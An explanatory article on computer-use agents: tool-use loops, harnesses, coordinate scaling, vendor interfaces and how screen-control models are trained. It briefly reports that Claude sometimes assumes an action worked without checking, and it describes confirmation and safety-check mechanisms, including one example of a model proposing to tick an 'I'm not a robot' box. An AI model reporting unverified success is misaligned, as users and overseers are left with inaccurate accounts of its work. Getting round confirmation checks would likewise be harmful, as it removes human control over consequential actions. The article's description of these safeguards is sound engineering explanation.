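# How language models operate computers through tool-use loops, and where they fail

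## What is a tool-use loop?

A tool-use loop is a cycle that lets a language model act on a computer. The model takes in text (and, in newer models, images) and produces text in response. It can write a request to add a ten o'clock meeting to a calendar, but this text alone doesn't change the calendar. A second program has to find the request in the model's output, carry it out and send back a report of what happened. The model takes in this report and produces its next output, which may contain another request. The cycle repeats until the model produces an output with no request or the second program reaches a limit that its developer set.

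The second program is the *harness*. Each action it offers the model is a *tool*, which has a name and a set of inputs. A *tool call* is the model's structured request to run a tool with given inputs, and a *tool result* is the text, image or error that the harness sends back. The cycle of call, execution and result is the *agent loop*. An *agent* is the model together with the loop and the tools. Companies that sell models to developers usually market the ability to call tools as "tool use" or "function calling".

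### From description to action

The model needs a description of a tool before it can call it, so the harness sends a list of tools along with the user's request. Each entry gives the tool's name, a short explanation of when to use it and a specification of its inputs. According to *Function calling*, OpenAI's guide for developers who build on its GPT models, these descriptions go into the system message, a block of instructions that accompanies the conversation, in a syntax that the model learned in training. Like other input, they take up part of the *context window*, the amount of text and images a model can take in at once, and developers pay for them. OpenAI suggests offering fewer than about twenty tools at the start of a turn, because models choose more accurately from a short list.

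The tool call is also text, but it has a rigid format because an ordinary program has to act on it. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* specifies that a call from a Claude model has an identifier, the tool's name and inputs that should match the tool's description. A program would have to interpret "I should look at Monday first", but it can pass `list_calendar_events` with the date `2026-03-30` straight to a function. The tool result repeats the call's identifier, so each result can be matched to its call when one response contains several calls.

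Stripped of detail, the whole loop fits in ten lines:

```
history = tool descriptions + user's request
repeat up to LIMIT times:
    response = model(history)
    add response to history
    if response contains no tool call:
        return response                       # exit 1: no further call
    for each tool call in response:
        result = run the call if permitted, otherwise an error
        add result to history
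return "stopped at the limit"                 # exit 2: iteration limit
```

The lines that add to the history are necessary because the model retains nothing between responses. On every pass, the harness resends the original request along with every earlier call and result. This lets the model take account of something that happened five steps ago, but it also makes the input grow with every step, so a long enough task will fill the context window.

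The first exit depends on the model. A response without a call usually contains the final answer, but Anthropic's *How tool use works* lists other ways for a response to end, including a refusal and a cap on output length. A harness that treats every response without a call as a finished job will sometimes be wrong. The sample loop in Anthropic's *Computer use tool* labels this exit "task complete", though the code has established only that there were no calls to answer. The harness alone controls the second exit. Anthropic's sample allows ten rounds by default, to keep an endless loop from running up charges. Cua's *Agent Loops*, the documentation of another developer's harness, also describes a spending cap.

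### A calendar example

Anthropic's *Tutorial* on building a tool-using agent works through a case with no screen in it. The user asks the agent to check what is on the calendar for Monday, March 30, 2026, and then to schedule a one-hour planning session that day without a conflict. The harness offers two tools. `list_calendar_events` takes a date. `create_calendar_event` needs a title, a start and an end, and also accepts a list of attendees and a rule for repeating the event. A run goes like this:

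1. The harness sends the model the two descriptions and the user's request. The model responds with a call to `list_calendar_events` for March 30.
2. The harness runs the function, which returns one entry, "Existing meeting", from 14:00 to 15:00. It adds the call and the result to the history and sends everything to the model again.
3. The model responds with a call to `create_calendar_event`, with a start of 10:00 and an end of 11:00.
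4. The harness runs this function too. It gets back an event number and the status "created", and sends the longer history a third time.
5. The model responds in ordinary prose: there was a meeting from two to three, and the planning session is now at ten. The response contains no call, so the loop ends.

The user typed one request and the model ran three times. The harness does not fix the number of runs or the order of the calls. This is the main difference from a conventional script, whose author has to lay out the steps beforehand. The model can also put several calls into one response when they do not depend on each other. That would not have made sense here, because the choice of ten o'clock depended on what the first call returned.

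The harness returns errors to the model the same way it returns successful results. In another version of the example, the user wants to invite fifteen people, but the calendar function accepts at most ten. The harness catches the error rather than crashing, and sends its text to the model as a tool result with an error flag, so the model can respond to it. In the tutorial's sample output, the model explains the limit and offers either to split the meeting into two sessions or to invite ten people of the user's choosing.

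The tutorial has no real calendar. To keep the code self-contained, Anthropic wrote functions that return the same existing meeting for any date and the same event number for any event. The model still reports that it has scheduled the session, because the tool result has the status "created" and the model has nothing else to base its report on. A wrong or incomplete result from a real calendar would mislead it in the same way.

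### Who touches the machine

Anthropic writes, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model receives a tool's description and results, but never its code. Most tools run in the developer's application. A few, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers, where Anthropic operates the loop (with its own iteration limit) and the developer reads the results afterwards. In both cases, ordinary software receives the model's requests and determines what to execute. It can run a call, reject it, hold it until a person approves, or withhold a tool from the model. Anthropic advises developers who want human confirmation of consequential actions to put the check immediately before each action, since a single response can request several in a row.

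The separation between model and machine does not guarantee much safety by itself, because a harness applies only the checks that its developer wrote. One of the common tools that Anthropic defines runs shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system and can do nearly anything that the user's account can do. If a harness offers that tool and executes every command without a check, the model in practice chooses the actions, even though it is still separate from the machine. It is therefore most useful to know which tools an agent's harness offers and which calls it lets through.

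Many developers don't write the loop themselves. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a kit that lets developers embed the loop from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in other applications and configure its tools, permissions and cost limits.

### How the loop developed

Researchers were training software to operate websites before language models were good at it. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) introduced a platform on which agents completed web tasks through low-level keyboard and mouse actions. Crowdworkers wrote the tasks as questions and recorded themselves finding the answers on real sites. The researchers stored the web traffic so that agents could practise on a copy that stayed the same between attempts. The agents learned by imitating the recordings and by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for success. The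 project's contribution was a way to train and grade agents on the open web. Its agents did not start from a large pretrained language model, so they lacked the general knowledge that one would have provided.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, a text-only browser. At each step, the model received a written summary of the current state, including the question and the visible part of the page, and had to respond with one of a few commands: search, follow a link, find a phrase, scroll, go back, quote a passage or stop. A program carried out the command and wrote a new summary. Any other output had no effect but still counted towards the maximum number of actions. This is recognisably the modern loop, which also ends when the model stops or reaches a limit, but there were two differences. The model started each step with a fresh context,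 so the summary was its only memory. It also needed special training, because a model trained only on ordinary text does not know the format of the commands. The team collected about 6,000 demonstrations from people using the same browser.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), short for reasoning and acting, did not use that training. It instead put between one and six worked examples in an existing model's prompt, each alternating between a thought in plain language, an action and the resulting observation. If $A$ is the set of actions available to an agent and $L$ is the set of everything it could write, ReAct enlarges the choice at each step from $A$ to $A \cup L$. A thought belongs to $L$, so it changes nothing outside the model and returns no observation. It only adds to the context for the next step, for instance by noting that a search failed and that another phrase might work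 better. In the question-answering experiments, the actions were searching Wikipedia, looking up text within a page and a "finish" action that delivered the answer. The model often repeated its earlier thoughts and actions, but the experiments capped the number of steps at seven for one set of questions and five for another, which limited how long the repetition could continue.

Researchers dispute whether ReAct's results come from alternating thoughts with actions. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) examined ReAct on tasks such as AlfWorld, a text game about household chores, and attributed the model's success to the close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the task at hand. Changes as small as swapping in synonyms could hurt performance. This is a serious objection to Yao and colleagues' explanation and to the expectation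 that the prompt format will produce planning ability. It is a much weaker objection to the loop, since a model that acts without writing thoughts still needs something to execute its actions and return observations. Reasoning between calls has also outlasted the original prompts. OpenAI, for example, requires developers using its reasoning models to send the reasoning items from a response back to the model together with the tool results.

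ReAct left open how a model could learn when a tool is worth calling. In February 2023 Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, proposed that the model work this out from its own predictions. They had a model insert possible calls into a large body of text, to tools such as a calculator, a calendar and a Wikipedia search, and ran them all. Then they kept a call at position $i$ only if

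$$L_i^- - L_i^+ \ge \tau_f$$

$L$ is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the words that come next. $L_i^+$ is the loss when the model has both the call and its result, $L_i^-$ is the lower of two losses, one with no call and one with the call but not its result, and $\tau_f$ is a threshold. The team kept a call if its result made the following text easier to predict. In a sentence saying that 400 of 1,400 participants (29%) passed a test, a calculator call just before the percentage would help. The team then trained the model on the text with the remaining calls in place.

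Toolformer also shows more plainly than later products how a tool call works. The model writes until it produces an arrow, which signals that a result should follow. The program then interrupts it, runs the tool, pastes in the result and lets the model continue writing. But Toolformer had no real loop. The method generated each call independently, so the training text contained no examples of one tool's output being used as another's input, and the tests allowed only one call per question. Toolformer could not have done the calendar task above, whose second step depends on the first.

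In June 2023 OpenAI turned tool calling into a commercial feature. Developers could describe their own functions in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 would respond, where appropriate, with JSON that named a function and its inputs. The developer's code ran the function and passed the result back to the model. *OpenAI: Function calling and other API updates* (Willison, 2023), a note published the day of the announcement, called this "effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern". Because the models could already produce the call format, developers no longer had to collect demonstrations, as the WebGPT team had, or write out example runs, as Yao and colleagues had.

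Each of these tools still worked with only one service, which someone had to connect. Computer use removed that restriction by giving the model screenshots and letting it request mouse and keyboard actions, so in principle it can operate any program with a window. Anthropic released computer use to developers as a beta in October 2024. The first version's basic actions were taking a screenshot, clicking, typing, pressing keys and moving the pointer.

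Anthropic left developers to supply the computer and the harness. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, included both. A subscriber could type a request and watch the agent carry it out in a browser that OpenAI hosted. Later that year, OpenAI moved the capability into ChatGPT agent. The team's codename for the computer-use part was "World of Bits 2", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*. The aim was much the same as in 2017, but reinforcement learning now started from a pretrained model that could already do the basic tasks.

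In September 2025, Anthropic's documentation still described computer use as a beta. The version dated August 2026 needs no beta label. It works with Anthropic's current models, from the small Claude Haiku 5.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, and is also available through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Developers now turn it on by adding one line to the same list of tools that holds the calendar functions.

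## What happens, step by step, when a model clicks a button?

The line that turns on computer use names `computer_toolset_20260801`, a set of 17 tools. The model receives their definitions, which add about 4,500 tokens to a request. (Tokens are the small pieces of text or image that a model takes in, and companies charge by the token.) The agent loop then runs as it did for the calendar, but it is much harder to tell from a call what it will do. A call to `create_calendar_event` can only create an event, whereas a click is a pair of numbers whose effect depends on what is at that point on the screen when the harness performs it.

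### One task, message by message

Anthropic illustrates the toolset with the request "Save a picture of a cat to my desktop." The sample harness runs a small Linux desktop, with Firefox and an office suite, in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment that limits what an agent's actions can reach. It draws this desktop on a virtual display and takes its screenshots from there. The exchange begins like this:

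1. The harness sends the user's sentence and the toolset. The model has no picture of the screen yet, so it responds with a call to `screenshot`, which has no inputs.
2. The harness captures the display and returns the image as the tool result.
3. The model writes that it will open the web browser and adds two calls: a `left_click` at (512, 742), near the bottom of the screen, and another `screenshot`.
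4. The harness clicks, captures the screen again and returns two results, the text "OK" and an image that should now show a browser window.
5. The model responds with three calls: a `left_click` at (640, 60), where the address bar would be, a `type` with the text "pictures of cats", and a `screenshot`.
6. The harness clicks, types and returns two acknowledgements and a new image. The image shows the words in the address bar but no search results, because nothing has pressed Return.

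Anthropic's examples stop there. To finish the job, the model would have to press Return, choose a picture, right-click it, find the browser's save command and select the desktop folder, with new screenshots along the way. Once a screenshot showed the file there, the model would reply in text without a tool call, and the loop would end.

Shortened a little, the first click of step 5 and its result look like this:

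```
call    { "type": "tool_use", "id": "toolu_01Hq",
          "name": "left_click", "toolset_name": "computer",
          "input": { "coordinate": [640, 60] } }

result  { "type": "tool_result", "tool_use_id": "toolu_01Hq",
          "toolset_name": "computer", "content": "OK" }
```

The toolset's name appears in both because a developer may have another tool called `left_click`, and the harness has to tell them apart. "OK" means only that the harness passed a click to the operating system. The harness would return the same "OK" if the click had landed on empty wallpaper. The model can find out what the click did only from the next screenshot, and Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking. It suggests telling Claude to take a screenshot after each step and state in one sentence whether the step succeeded.

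### The 17 actions

| Purpose | Tools | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| See the screen | `screenshot`, `zoom`, `cursor_position` | `zoom` takes the corners of a region |
| Click | `left_click`, `right_click`, `middle_click`, `double_click`, `triple_click` | a point, or none to click where the pointer already is; optionally a key to hold, such as Shift |
| Move and drag | `mouse_move`, `left_click_drag`, `left_mouse_down`, `left_mouse_up` | one point for a move, two for a drag |
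| Scroll | `scroll` | a direction and a number of wheel clicks |
| Use the keyboard | `type`, `key`, `hold_key` | text, or a key or combination; `key` can repeat up to 100 times |
| Pause | `wait` | up to 300 seconds |

There is no tool for opening a program or saving a file, so the model has to do these things as a person would, through icons, menus and shortcuts. `type` doesn't take a position as input. The characters go wherever the keyboard focus is, so the model normally has to click in a field first. Some controls are hard to operate with a mouse. Anthropic recommends keyboard shortcuts for dropdowns and scrollbars, and the separate press and release actions for selecting cells in a spreadsheet. Developers can't rewrite the definitions of these tools, but they can withhold any of them from the model.

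### Batch actions

Steps 3 and 5 each contain a *batch action*, several actions that the model requests in one response. Batches save time because every response requires a round trip to the model. Without them, the click, the typing and the screenshot in step 5 would take three round trips. A harness can run other groups of tool calls simultaneously, such as looking up two dates in a calendar, but it has to run a batch in order because the text in step 5 should go into the field that the click has just selected.

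For the same reason, the harness must stop at the first failure. Suppose the click in step 5 goes through but the typing fails. The harness must still return a result for each of the three actions. It returns "OK" for the click, an error with a short explanation for the typing, and an error with fixed wording for the screenshot: "Not executed: an earlier computer action in this turn failed." These results show which action ran, which one failed and which one the harness never tried, so the model can make a new plan. The model has no new image, though, because the harness skipped the screenshot, so the sensible next call is usually another `screenshot`.

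Anthropic's servers reject the next request if any call's result is missing, so a harness that reads only the first call in each response will break when the model sends several. Developers who can't support multiple calls can restrict the model to one per response.

Stopping at the first failure helps only if the harness detects it. The harness detects a screen it can't capture or a point outside the display, but a click that lands just beside the address bar produces no error, so the harness reports "OK" and types the next text into whatever had the focus before. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) describes this risk for an earlier, experimental batch tool. It recommends batches for actions that don't depend on each other's visible effects, such as filling in several fields of a form, and advises against them when the model is exploring an unfamiliar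 program or recovering from an error. Ending each batch with a screenshot gives the model a chance to catch such a mistake before the next batch.

### From the screenshot to the screen

The model gives every position in pixels from the top left corner of the screenshot it received. If the harness shrank that screenshot, the same coordinates refer to a different place on the real screen.

Anthropic's sample code works through a screen of 1512 by 982 pixels. The image may be at most 1,568 pixels on its long side and may contain at most 1.15 million pixels in total. The long side fits, but the total is about 1.48 million, so the harness has to shrink the image. Multiplying both sides by a scale $s$ multiplies the number of pixels by $s^2$, which is why the second limit involves a square root:

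$$s = \min\left(1,\ \frac{1568}{1512},\ \sqrt{\frac{1{,}150{,}000}{1512 \times 982}}\right) \approx \min(1,\ 1.04,\ 0.88) = 0.88$$

The model therefore receives an image of about 1330 by 864 pixels. If it asks for a click at (600, 400), the harness has to divide both numbers by the scale before it moves the mouse:

$$\left(\frac{600}{0.88},\ \frac{400}{0.88}\right) \approx (682,\ 455)$$

If the developer forgets this division, the mouse goes to (600, 400) on the real screen, 82 pixels too far left and 55 too high, which is easily enough to miss a button. The click always lands too close to the top left corner, and the error grows with distance from that corner. A click at (60, 40) would be off by only 8 pixels horizontally and 5 vertically and might still hit its target, while one at (1300, 840) would be off by 177 and 114. A developer who tested the harness only on menus near the top left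 could easily overlook the bug.

These limits apply to older models. Claude processes an image in squares of 28 by 28 pixels, each counting as one token. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, models from Claude 4.7 onwards accept up to 2,576 pixels on the long side and 4,784 squares. The screenshot in the example needs 54 × 36 = 1,944 squares, so it would fit without shrinking, and the scale would be 1. Shrinking it anyway, as the sample code does, loses some detail but reduces the count to 1,488. Larger screenshots still need scaling, even for the newer models. A screenshot of a 4K display, 3840 by 2160 pixels, shrinks to 2576 by 1449, a scale of about 0.67.

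In earlier versions of the tool, the developer declared the display's dimensions, and Anthropic's servers silently shrank any image that exceeded the limits. The model then chose its points on an image that didn't match the declared dimensions. Anthropic called this the primary cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions. The current toolset doesn't take display dimensions and rejects oversized screenshots, so the developer sees an error instead of unexplained misplaced clicks. The developer still has to scale the coordinates back.

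On Macs with high-density Retina displays, screenshots often have two pixels for every unit of the mouse's coordinate system. If the harness scales a click back to the size of the original screenshot, the click lands twice as far from the top-left corner as it should. The harness has to scale by the ratio of the screen's size in mouse coordinates to the size of the image the model received.

### Small print and slow pages

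Shrinking the screenshot also removes detail. A checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 4K display is only about 5 pixels wide in a 1280 by 720 screenshot, and would be about 11 at the newer limit of 2,576 pixels. The `zoom` tool recovers some of this detail. The model specifies a region of the screenshot, and the harness captures that part of the display at full resolution and returns it as a separate image. Anthropic lists file names, tab titles, line numbers and button labels as typical targets.

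Zooming does not change the coordinate system. If the model zooms in on the region from (100, 200) to (400, 350) and finds the button it needs in the middle of the enlarged image, it has to request a click at (250, 275), the button's position in the full screenshot. The harness then scales that point back to the screen as usual. The model also has to receive the enlarged image before it can locate the button, so it can't request the zoom and the click in the same batch.

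Timing causes another kind of error. If the harness takes a screenshot immediately after a click, the page may not have changed yet. The model could conclude that the click missed and repeat it, which is harmless on a menu but could place an order twice on an order form. The model can request a `wait`, but only if it recognises that the page is slow. Developers can also build a delay into the harness. Anthropic suggests half a second after each click. The sample code in Google's *Computer use* guide for Gemini models gives a page up to five seconds to load, then pauses for one more.

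### Why clicks miss

The pattern of the misses usually indicates the cause. If all clicks are off in the same direction, the harness is probably applying the screenshot's coordinates to a display of a different size. If clicks narrowly miss their targets, the targets may be very small, or the screenshot may have lost too much detail. The harness may also have distorted the screenshot by forcing a wide screen into a squarer format. Zooming can help with small targets, as can enlarging the interface in the browser or display settings.

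When the model clicks the wrong control altogether, the coordinate arithmetic is usually correct. The instruction may be ambiguous, such as "click Submit" on a page with several similar buttons, or there may be a similar-looking control nearby. Anthropic recommends describing the colour and position of the intended button. If accuracy is poor everywhere, the screenshots may be too small. Anthropic suggests starting at 1280 by 720 pixels for most models and advises against anything below 960 by 540. It also recommends placing the written instruction before the image in the request, so that the model processes the image with the instruction already in context.

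Some of the error comes from the model itself. Anthropic describes Claude's coordinates as approximate, and a model that reasons better doesn't necessarily click more accurately. In Anthropic's internal tests in spring 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to click more accurately than Claude Opus 4.6, the stronger reasoner. Anthropic also found no consistent benefit from cutting screenshots into tiles or drawing a coordinate grid over them. It gave no figures for these comparisons, and newer models may behave differently.

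Sometimes the click works, but the screenshot doesn't show the result. The operating system draws certain dropdown menus outside the part of the window that a browser screenshot captures, so the menu opens but is missing from the model's image. Better scaling can't fix this. The agent has to choose the menu item with the keyboard or through code that acts on the page directly.

### How OpenAI's and Google's interfaces compare

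OpenAI and Google offer computer use through much the same loop, but their interfaces differ in ways that affect what a developer has to build.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the action | the developer's harness | the developer's harness; a browser hosted by OpenAI is a separate option | the developer's harness |
| How coordinates are expressed | pixels of the screenshot | pixels of the screenshot | a grid from 0 to 999 in each direction |
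| How the interface signals a need for confirmation | no signal | a list of pending safety checks | a `safety_decision` field |

OpenAI puts a batch of actions into a single call as an ordered list, and the harness returns one screenshot at the end. These calls arrive with the status "completed", which is easy to misread. It means that the model has finished writing the call, but the harness hasn't carried it out yet. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI recommends a different method, in which the model writes a short program that operates the mouse or the browser, and the harness runs it. One call can then contain loops and conditions as well as clicks.

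Google's grid stays the same whatever the size of the screenshot. The harness divides each coordinate by 1,000 and multiplies it by the width or height of the screen. On the 1440 by 900 screen in Google's sample code, a click at (450, 120) on the grid becomes a click at pixel (648, 108). The point at (682, 455) in the earlier example would be about (451, 463) on the grid. Because the grid is fixed, the developer doesn't have to track how much the harness shrank each image. However, the model can't choose positions as finely on large displays. On a screen 3,840 pixels wide, one step of the grid is almost four pixels.

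The interfaces differ most in how they handle confirmation. Google's safety system can mark an action as allowed, as blocked or as `require_confirmation`, with an explanation for the user. If the user agrees, the harness performs the action and adds a `safety_acknowledgement` to the result. An older version of Google's guide, *Computer Use*, covers preview models from the Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 generations. In one of its examples, the model proposes ticking an "I'm not a robot" box, and the system requires a person's approval. That version also says that Google's terms forbid developers to bypass such confirmation requests. Under the current version, developers can switch off selected safety policies, such as the one covering changes to files.

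OpenAI's equivalent is a list of pending checks attached to the call. Each check has an ID, a type code and a message, according to OpenAI's *Class ResponseComputerToolCall.PendingSafetyCheck*, a reference page for Java programmers. The harness can return the checks the developer has acknowledged along with the screenshot. OpenAI doesn't treat the absence of a pending check as permission. The harness should apply its own rules, stop a batch before the first action that needs confirmation, and tell the model which actions ran and which didn't. Anthropic's interface has no such signal, so the harness has to decide on its own which actions to hold for approval.

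That is hard to do from coordinates alone. When a harness receives `left_click` at (640, 60), the call doesn't show whether the point is in a search field or on a "Buy now" button. Google's newer models add an `intent` to each action, such as "Click the search box to type the destination." This helps a person review the action, but the model that chose the point also writes the intent, so if it has misread the page, the intent may be wrong too.

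One of OpenAI's sample harnesses uses an independent check that looks up the rectangle occupied by the one control the task requires and blocks any click outside it. It repeats the lookup just before clicking, in case the page has moved. This works well when the developer knows the page in advance, but an agent browsing unfamiliar sites would need a more general rule. Because a single approved script can perform many actions, OpenAI tells developers to build permission checks into the functions the script can use, so that the checks apply to each action it attempts.

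## How do models learn to use a screen?

Even a harness that works perfectly will click the wrong button if the model gives it the wrong point. Choosing the right point takes two skills. *Grounding* is finding the place on the screen that matches a description, such as "the Save button". *Planning* is working out that Save is the button to press next.

A model can be good at choosing what to click but bad at locating it on the screen. *UI-TARS* (2025), the technical report on a screen-control model from ByteDance, compares models on ScreenSpot, a test of pointing at controls in screenshots. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 18.3% when it had to give the coordinates itself, and 81.4% when it only had to say what to click and a small specialist model supplied the coordinates. On OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks, GPT-4o completed 5.0% of the tasks alone and between 14.6% and 17.0% with one of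 four specialist models pointing for it. Better pointing roughly tripled the score, but the pairs still failed more than 80% of the tasks, so pointing was not the only problem. UI-TARS, like Claude, does both jobs in a single model.

### How a screenshot becomes a click

An image encoder converts each small square of the screenshot into a token, a list of numbers that represents the square's contents, such as an edge, a patch of blue or part of a letter. The model processes these tokens in one sequence with the words of the request. It gives a screen location as text, by writing the digits of the coordinates in a tool call.

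Training teaches the model which digits go with which place. The UI-TARS developers took the rectangle around each control, averaged its corners to find the centre, and expressed the result as a fraction of the screen's width and height. Suppose a Save button stretches from (1180, 40) to (1260, 72) on a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels. The correct answer is then

$$\left(\frac{1180+1260}{2 \times 1920},\ \frac{40+72}{2 \times 1080}\right) \approx (0.635,\ 0.052)$$

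Like Google's grid, these fractions don't depend on the screen's resolution.

Small targets are easy to miss. A 10-by-10-pixel icon covers about 1/20,000 of that screen, and if the model's horizontal fraction is off by 0.003, the click lands almost 6 pixels from the centre, outside the icon. The icon is also hard to see because it would fill only about an eighth of one of Claude's 28-pixel squares, so a single list of numbers has to represent both the icon and its surroundings. Dense layouts are difficult too, because a screen may hold hundreds of controls, many of them alike. To find "the Delete button for the March invoice", the model has to match a button to the right row of a table.

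An icon without a label gives the model no words to match against the description. The model must either have learned that a floppy disk means "save" or infer the meaning from the surroundings. *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists icon-only controls and similar-looking options among the designs that suit people but confuse agents. It also lists signals that appear only briefly or when the pointer hovers over something, which an agent can miss because it receives separate snapshots. The team built pairs of interfaces with the same functions and made the states and controls more explicit in one of each pair. With all the changes combined, success on the affected tasks rose by as much as 46 percentage points without any change to the models.

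### Measuring grounding with ScreenSpot-Pro

ScreenSpot-Pro tests pointing under these difficult conditions. Experts annotated tasks in high-resolution screenshots from 23 professional applications, covering five industries and three operating systems. The model receives an image and an instruction and has to return a point, which counts as correct if it falls inside the rectangle around the target.

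| Model | Score | Published |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.8% | January 2025 |
| Claude, first computer-use version | 17.1% | January 2025 |
| UI-TARS, 72 billion parameters | 38.1% | January 2025 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.9% | September 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.3% | September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.7% | September 2026 |

The 2025 figures come from *UI-TARS*. The later figures come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, and are for models working without extra tools. The best score in the table rose from 38.1% to 92.7% in under two years, though GPT-6 Astra still misses about one target in fourteen.

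Icons were much harder than text for the older models. The largest UI-TARS model found 50.9% of text targets but only 17.5% of icons. OpenAI's announcement gives only total scores, so it is unclear how much of that gap remains. The test also measures little planning, because each item is a single click on a still image and the instruction specifies the target. Scores on whole tasks are lower.

### Labelled screenshots

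The first stage of training is supervised learning, which uses many examples with correct answers and changes the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to make those answers more likely. ("72B" means 72 billion parameters.) Grounding examples are fairly easy to produce, because the software that draws a page already stores the position of every button. The UI-TARS developers collected screenshots from websites, apps and operating systems and used parsing tools to extract each element's type, text and rectangle. They added public datasets with 18.4 million labelled elements: 14.8 million from the web, 2.5 million from mobile devices and 1.1 million from desktops. Their report prints an asterisk in place of the size of their own collection.

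Besides pointing, the model learned from the examples to describe individual elements, caption whole screens and answer questions about them. In another exercise, it received two consecutive screenshots and had to say what had changed and whether someone had clicked or typed in between. An agent needs this skill to tell whether its last click worked.

### Recorded demonstrations

Labelled elements teach a model where things are, but not what to do with them. Developers teach that by imitation, recording people as they complete tasks and training the model to predict each next action. These recordings are much scarcer than labelled elements. The public datasets behind UI-TARS held about 145,000 recordings from mobile devices, 6,400 from the web and none from desktops. The team made its own recordings on PCs, again without saying how many, and added about 6 million illustrated software tutorials.

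*OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) released the kind of desktop data that was missing. Its recording tool ran in the background on people's own computers and captured video, mouse and keyboard signals, and the accessibility tree (the structured list of controls that screen readers use). The dataset has 22,625 tasks from Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, averaging 18.6 steps each.

The raw recordings can contain thousands of tiny mouse movements for a single task, so the team merged the recorded events into clicks, drags and typed strings. They paired each action with a screenshot from before the pointer began to move. In the frame just before a click, the pointer would already be on the button, and the model could have learned to click wherever the pointer was.

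A model trained only on screenshots paired with actions, taken from about 27,000 recordings, completed 4.4% of OSWorld tasks. The OpenCUA team therefore had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write reasoning for each step, covering what was on the screen, what the last action had changed and what to do next. A separate check flagged mistaken steps so that the model would not learn to copy them. The largest OpenCUA model reached 45.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark. The reasoning does not account for the whole difference, because the team also gave the model more history and a broader mix of data.

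When a model writes the reasoning afterwards, it has already seen the correct action, so it may produce a plausible justification instead of reasoning that would lead to the action. UI-TARS partly avoided this by having an early version of its model propose both a thought and an action, and keeping the thoughts that led to the correct action.

A model trained only on error-free demonstrations gets no examples of how to recover from a mistake, and it may keep clicking a button that doesn't respond. The UI-TARS developers ran their model on hundreds of virtual PCs and asked annotators to find its mistakes. For each one, the annotators supplied both the correct action and a sensible next step after the mistake. For example, if the model closed a page instead of bookmarking it, the next step was to reopen the page.

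The last stage of training used both the mistakes and the corrections, through a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Let $s$ be the situation, $a$ the mistaken action and $a'$ the correction. Training minimises the average of

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a' \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a' \mid s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a \mid s)}\right)$$

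Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model now gives an action, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the probability it gave before this stage, $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss falls when the correction gains probability relative to the mistake. With a limit of 15 steps, this stage raised the 72B model's OSWorld score from 18.8% to 22.7%, and the 7B model's from 17.7% to 18.7%. The three phases of training used about 50 billion tokens in total.

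### Practice in virtual machines

A recording shows one way to do a task, but it can't tell the model whether its own way would have worked. *EvoCUA* (2026), a paper on an open model that reached 56.7% on OSWorld, attributes part of the remaining gap to the best closed systems to the limits of learning from stored recordings alone. Reinforcement learning lets the model practise instead:

1. The training system starts a virtual machine, a simulated computer, from a saved state and gives the model a task.
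2. The model attempts the task through the agent loop.
3. A script inspects the final state, such as the contents of a file or a system setting, and returns a score between 0 and 1.
4. The system repeats the task from the same saved state and compares the scores.
5. It adjusts the model so that the outputs from the better attempts become more likely.

The comparison in step 4 usually takes the form

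$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Every action in an attempt receives the same value, so a successful attempt also reinforces its needless clicks.

If all sixteen attempts succeed or all fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore look for tasks of medium difficulty. *Qwen-CUA* (Qwen Team and XLANG Lab, 2026) kept only tasks that its model solved in some but not all of eight trial attempts.

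This kind of practice takes a lot of computing power. The Qwen-CUA team built about 40,000 checkable tasks and had access to nearly 100,000 virtual processors for the simulated computers. One full training run took 512 graphics processors about five days. During that run, the model's average score on tasks held back from training rose from 0.734 to 0.770, then slipped to 0.762 by the end. The finished model scored 86.2% on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 73.3% for Qwen3.7. The team updated both the demonstrations and the practice tasks over several rounds, so these results don't show how much each stage contributed.

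### Which parts of the training matter

In *SCALECUA*, Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed parts of their method one at a time. They released their code, models and data. Their best model has only 9 billion parameters.

| Version | OSWorld score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 68.7% |
| Without favouring tasks that the model solves about half the time | 63.7% |
| Without dividing long attempts into segments with a few recent screenshots | 62.2% |
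| Without the generated tasks | 43.9% |

The last row is the starting model's score, so comparing against it measures the benefit of the whole method more than the quality of the tasks. When the team split failed tasks into easier pieces and combined solved ones into harder tasks, the score rose from 64.6% to 68.7%, a narrower comparison that is more useful for judging the tasks.

Practice also works better after imitation. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) reports similar tests on another small model, in which skipping the supervised stage hurt performance the most. This fits the formula above, since a model that never succeeds gets the same score on every attempt. Partial credit helps for the same reason. Without it, the average over eight benchmarks fell from 53.4 to 51.2.

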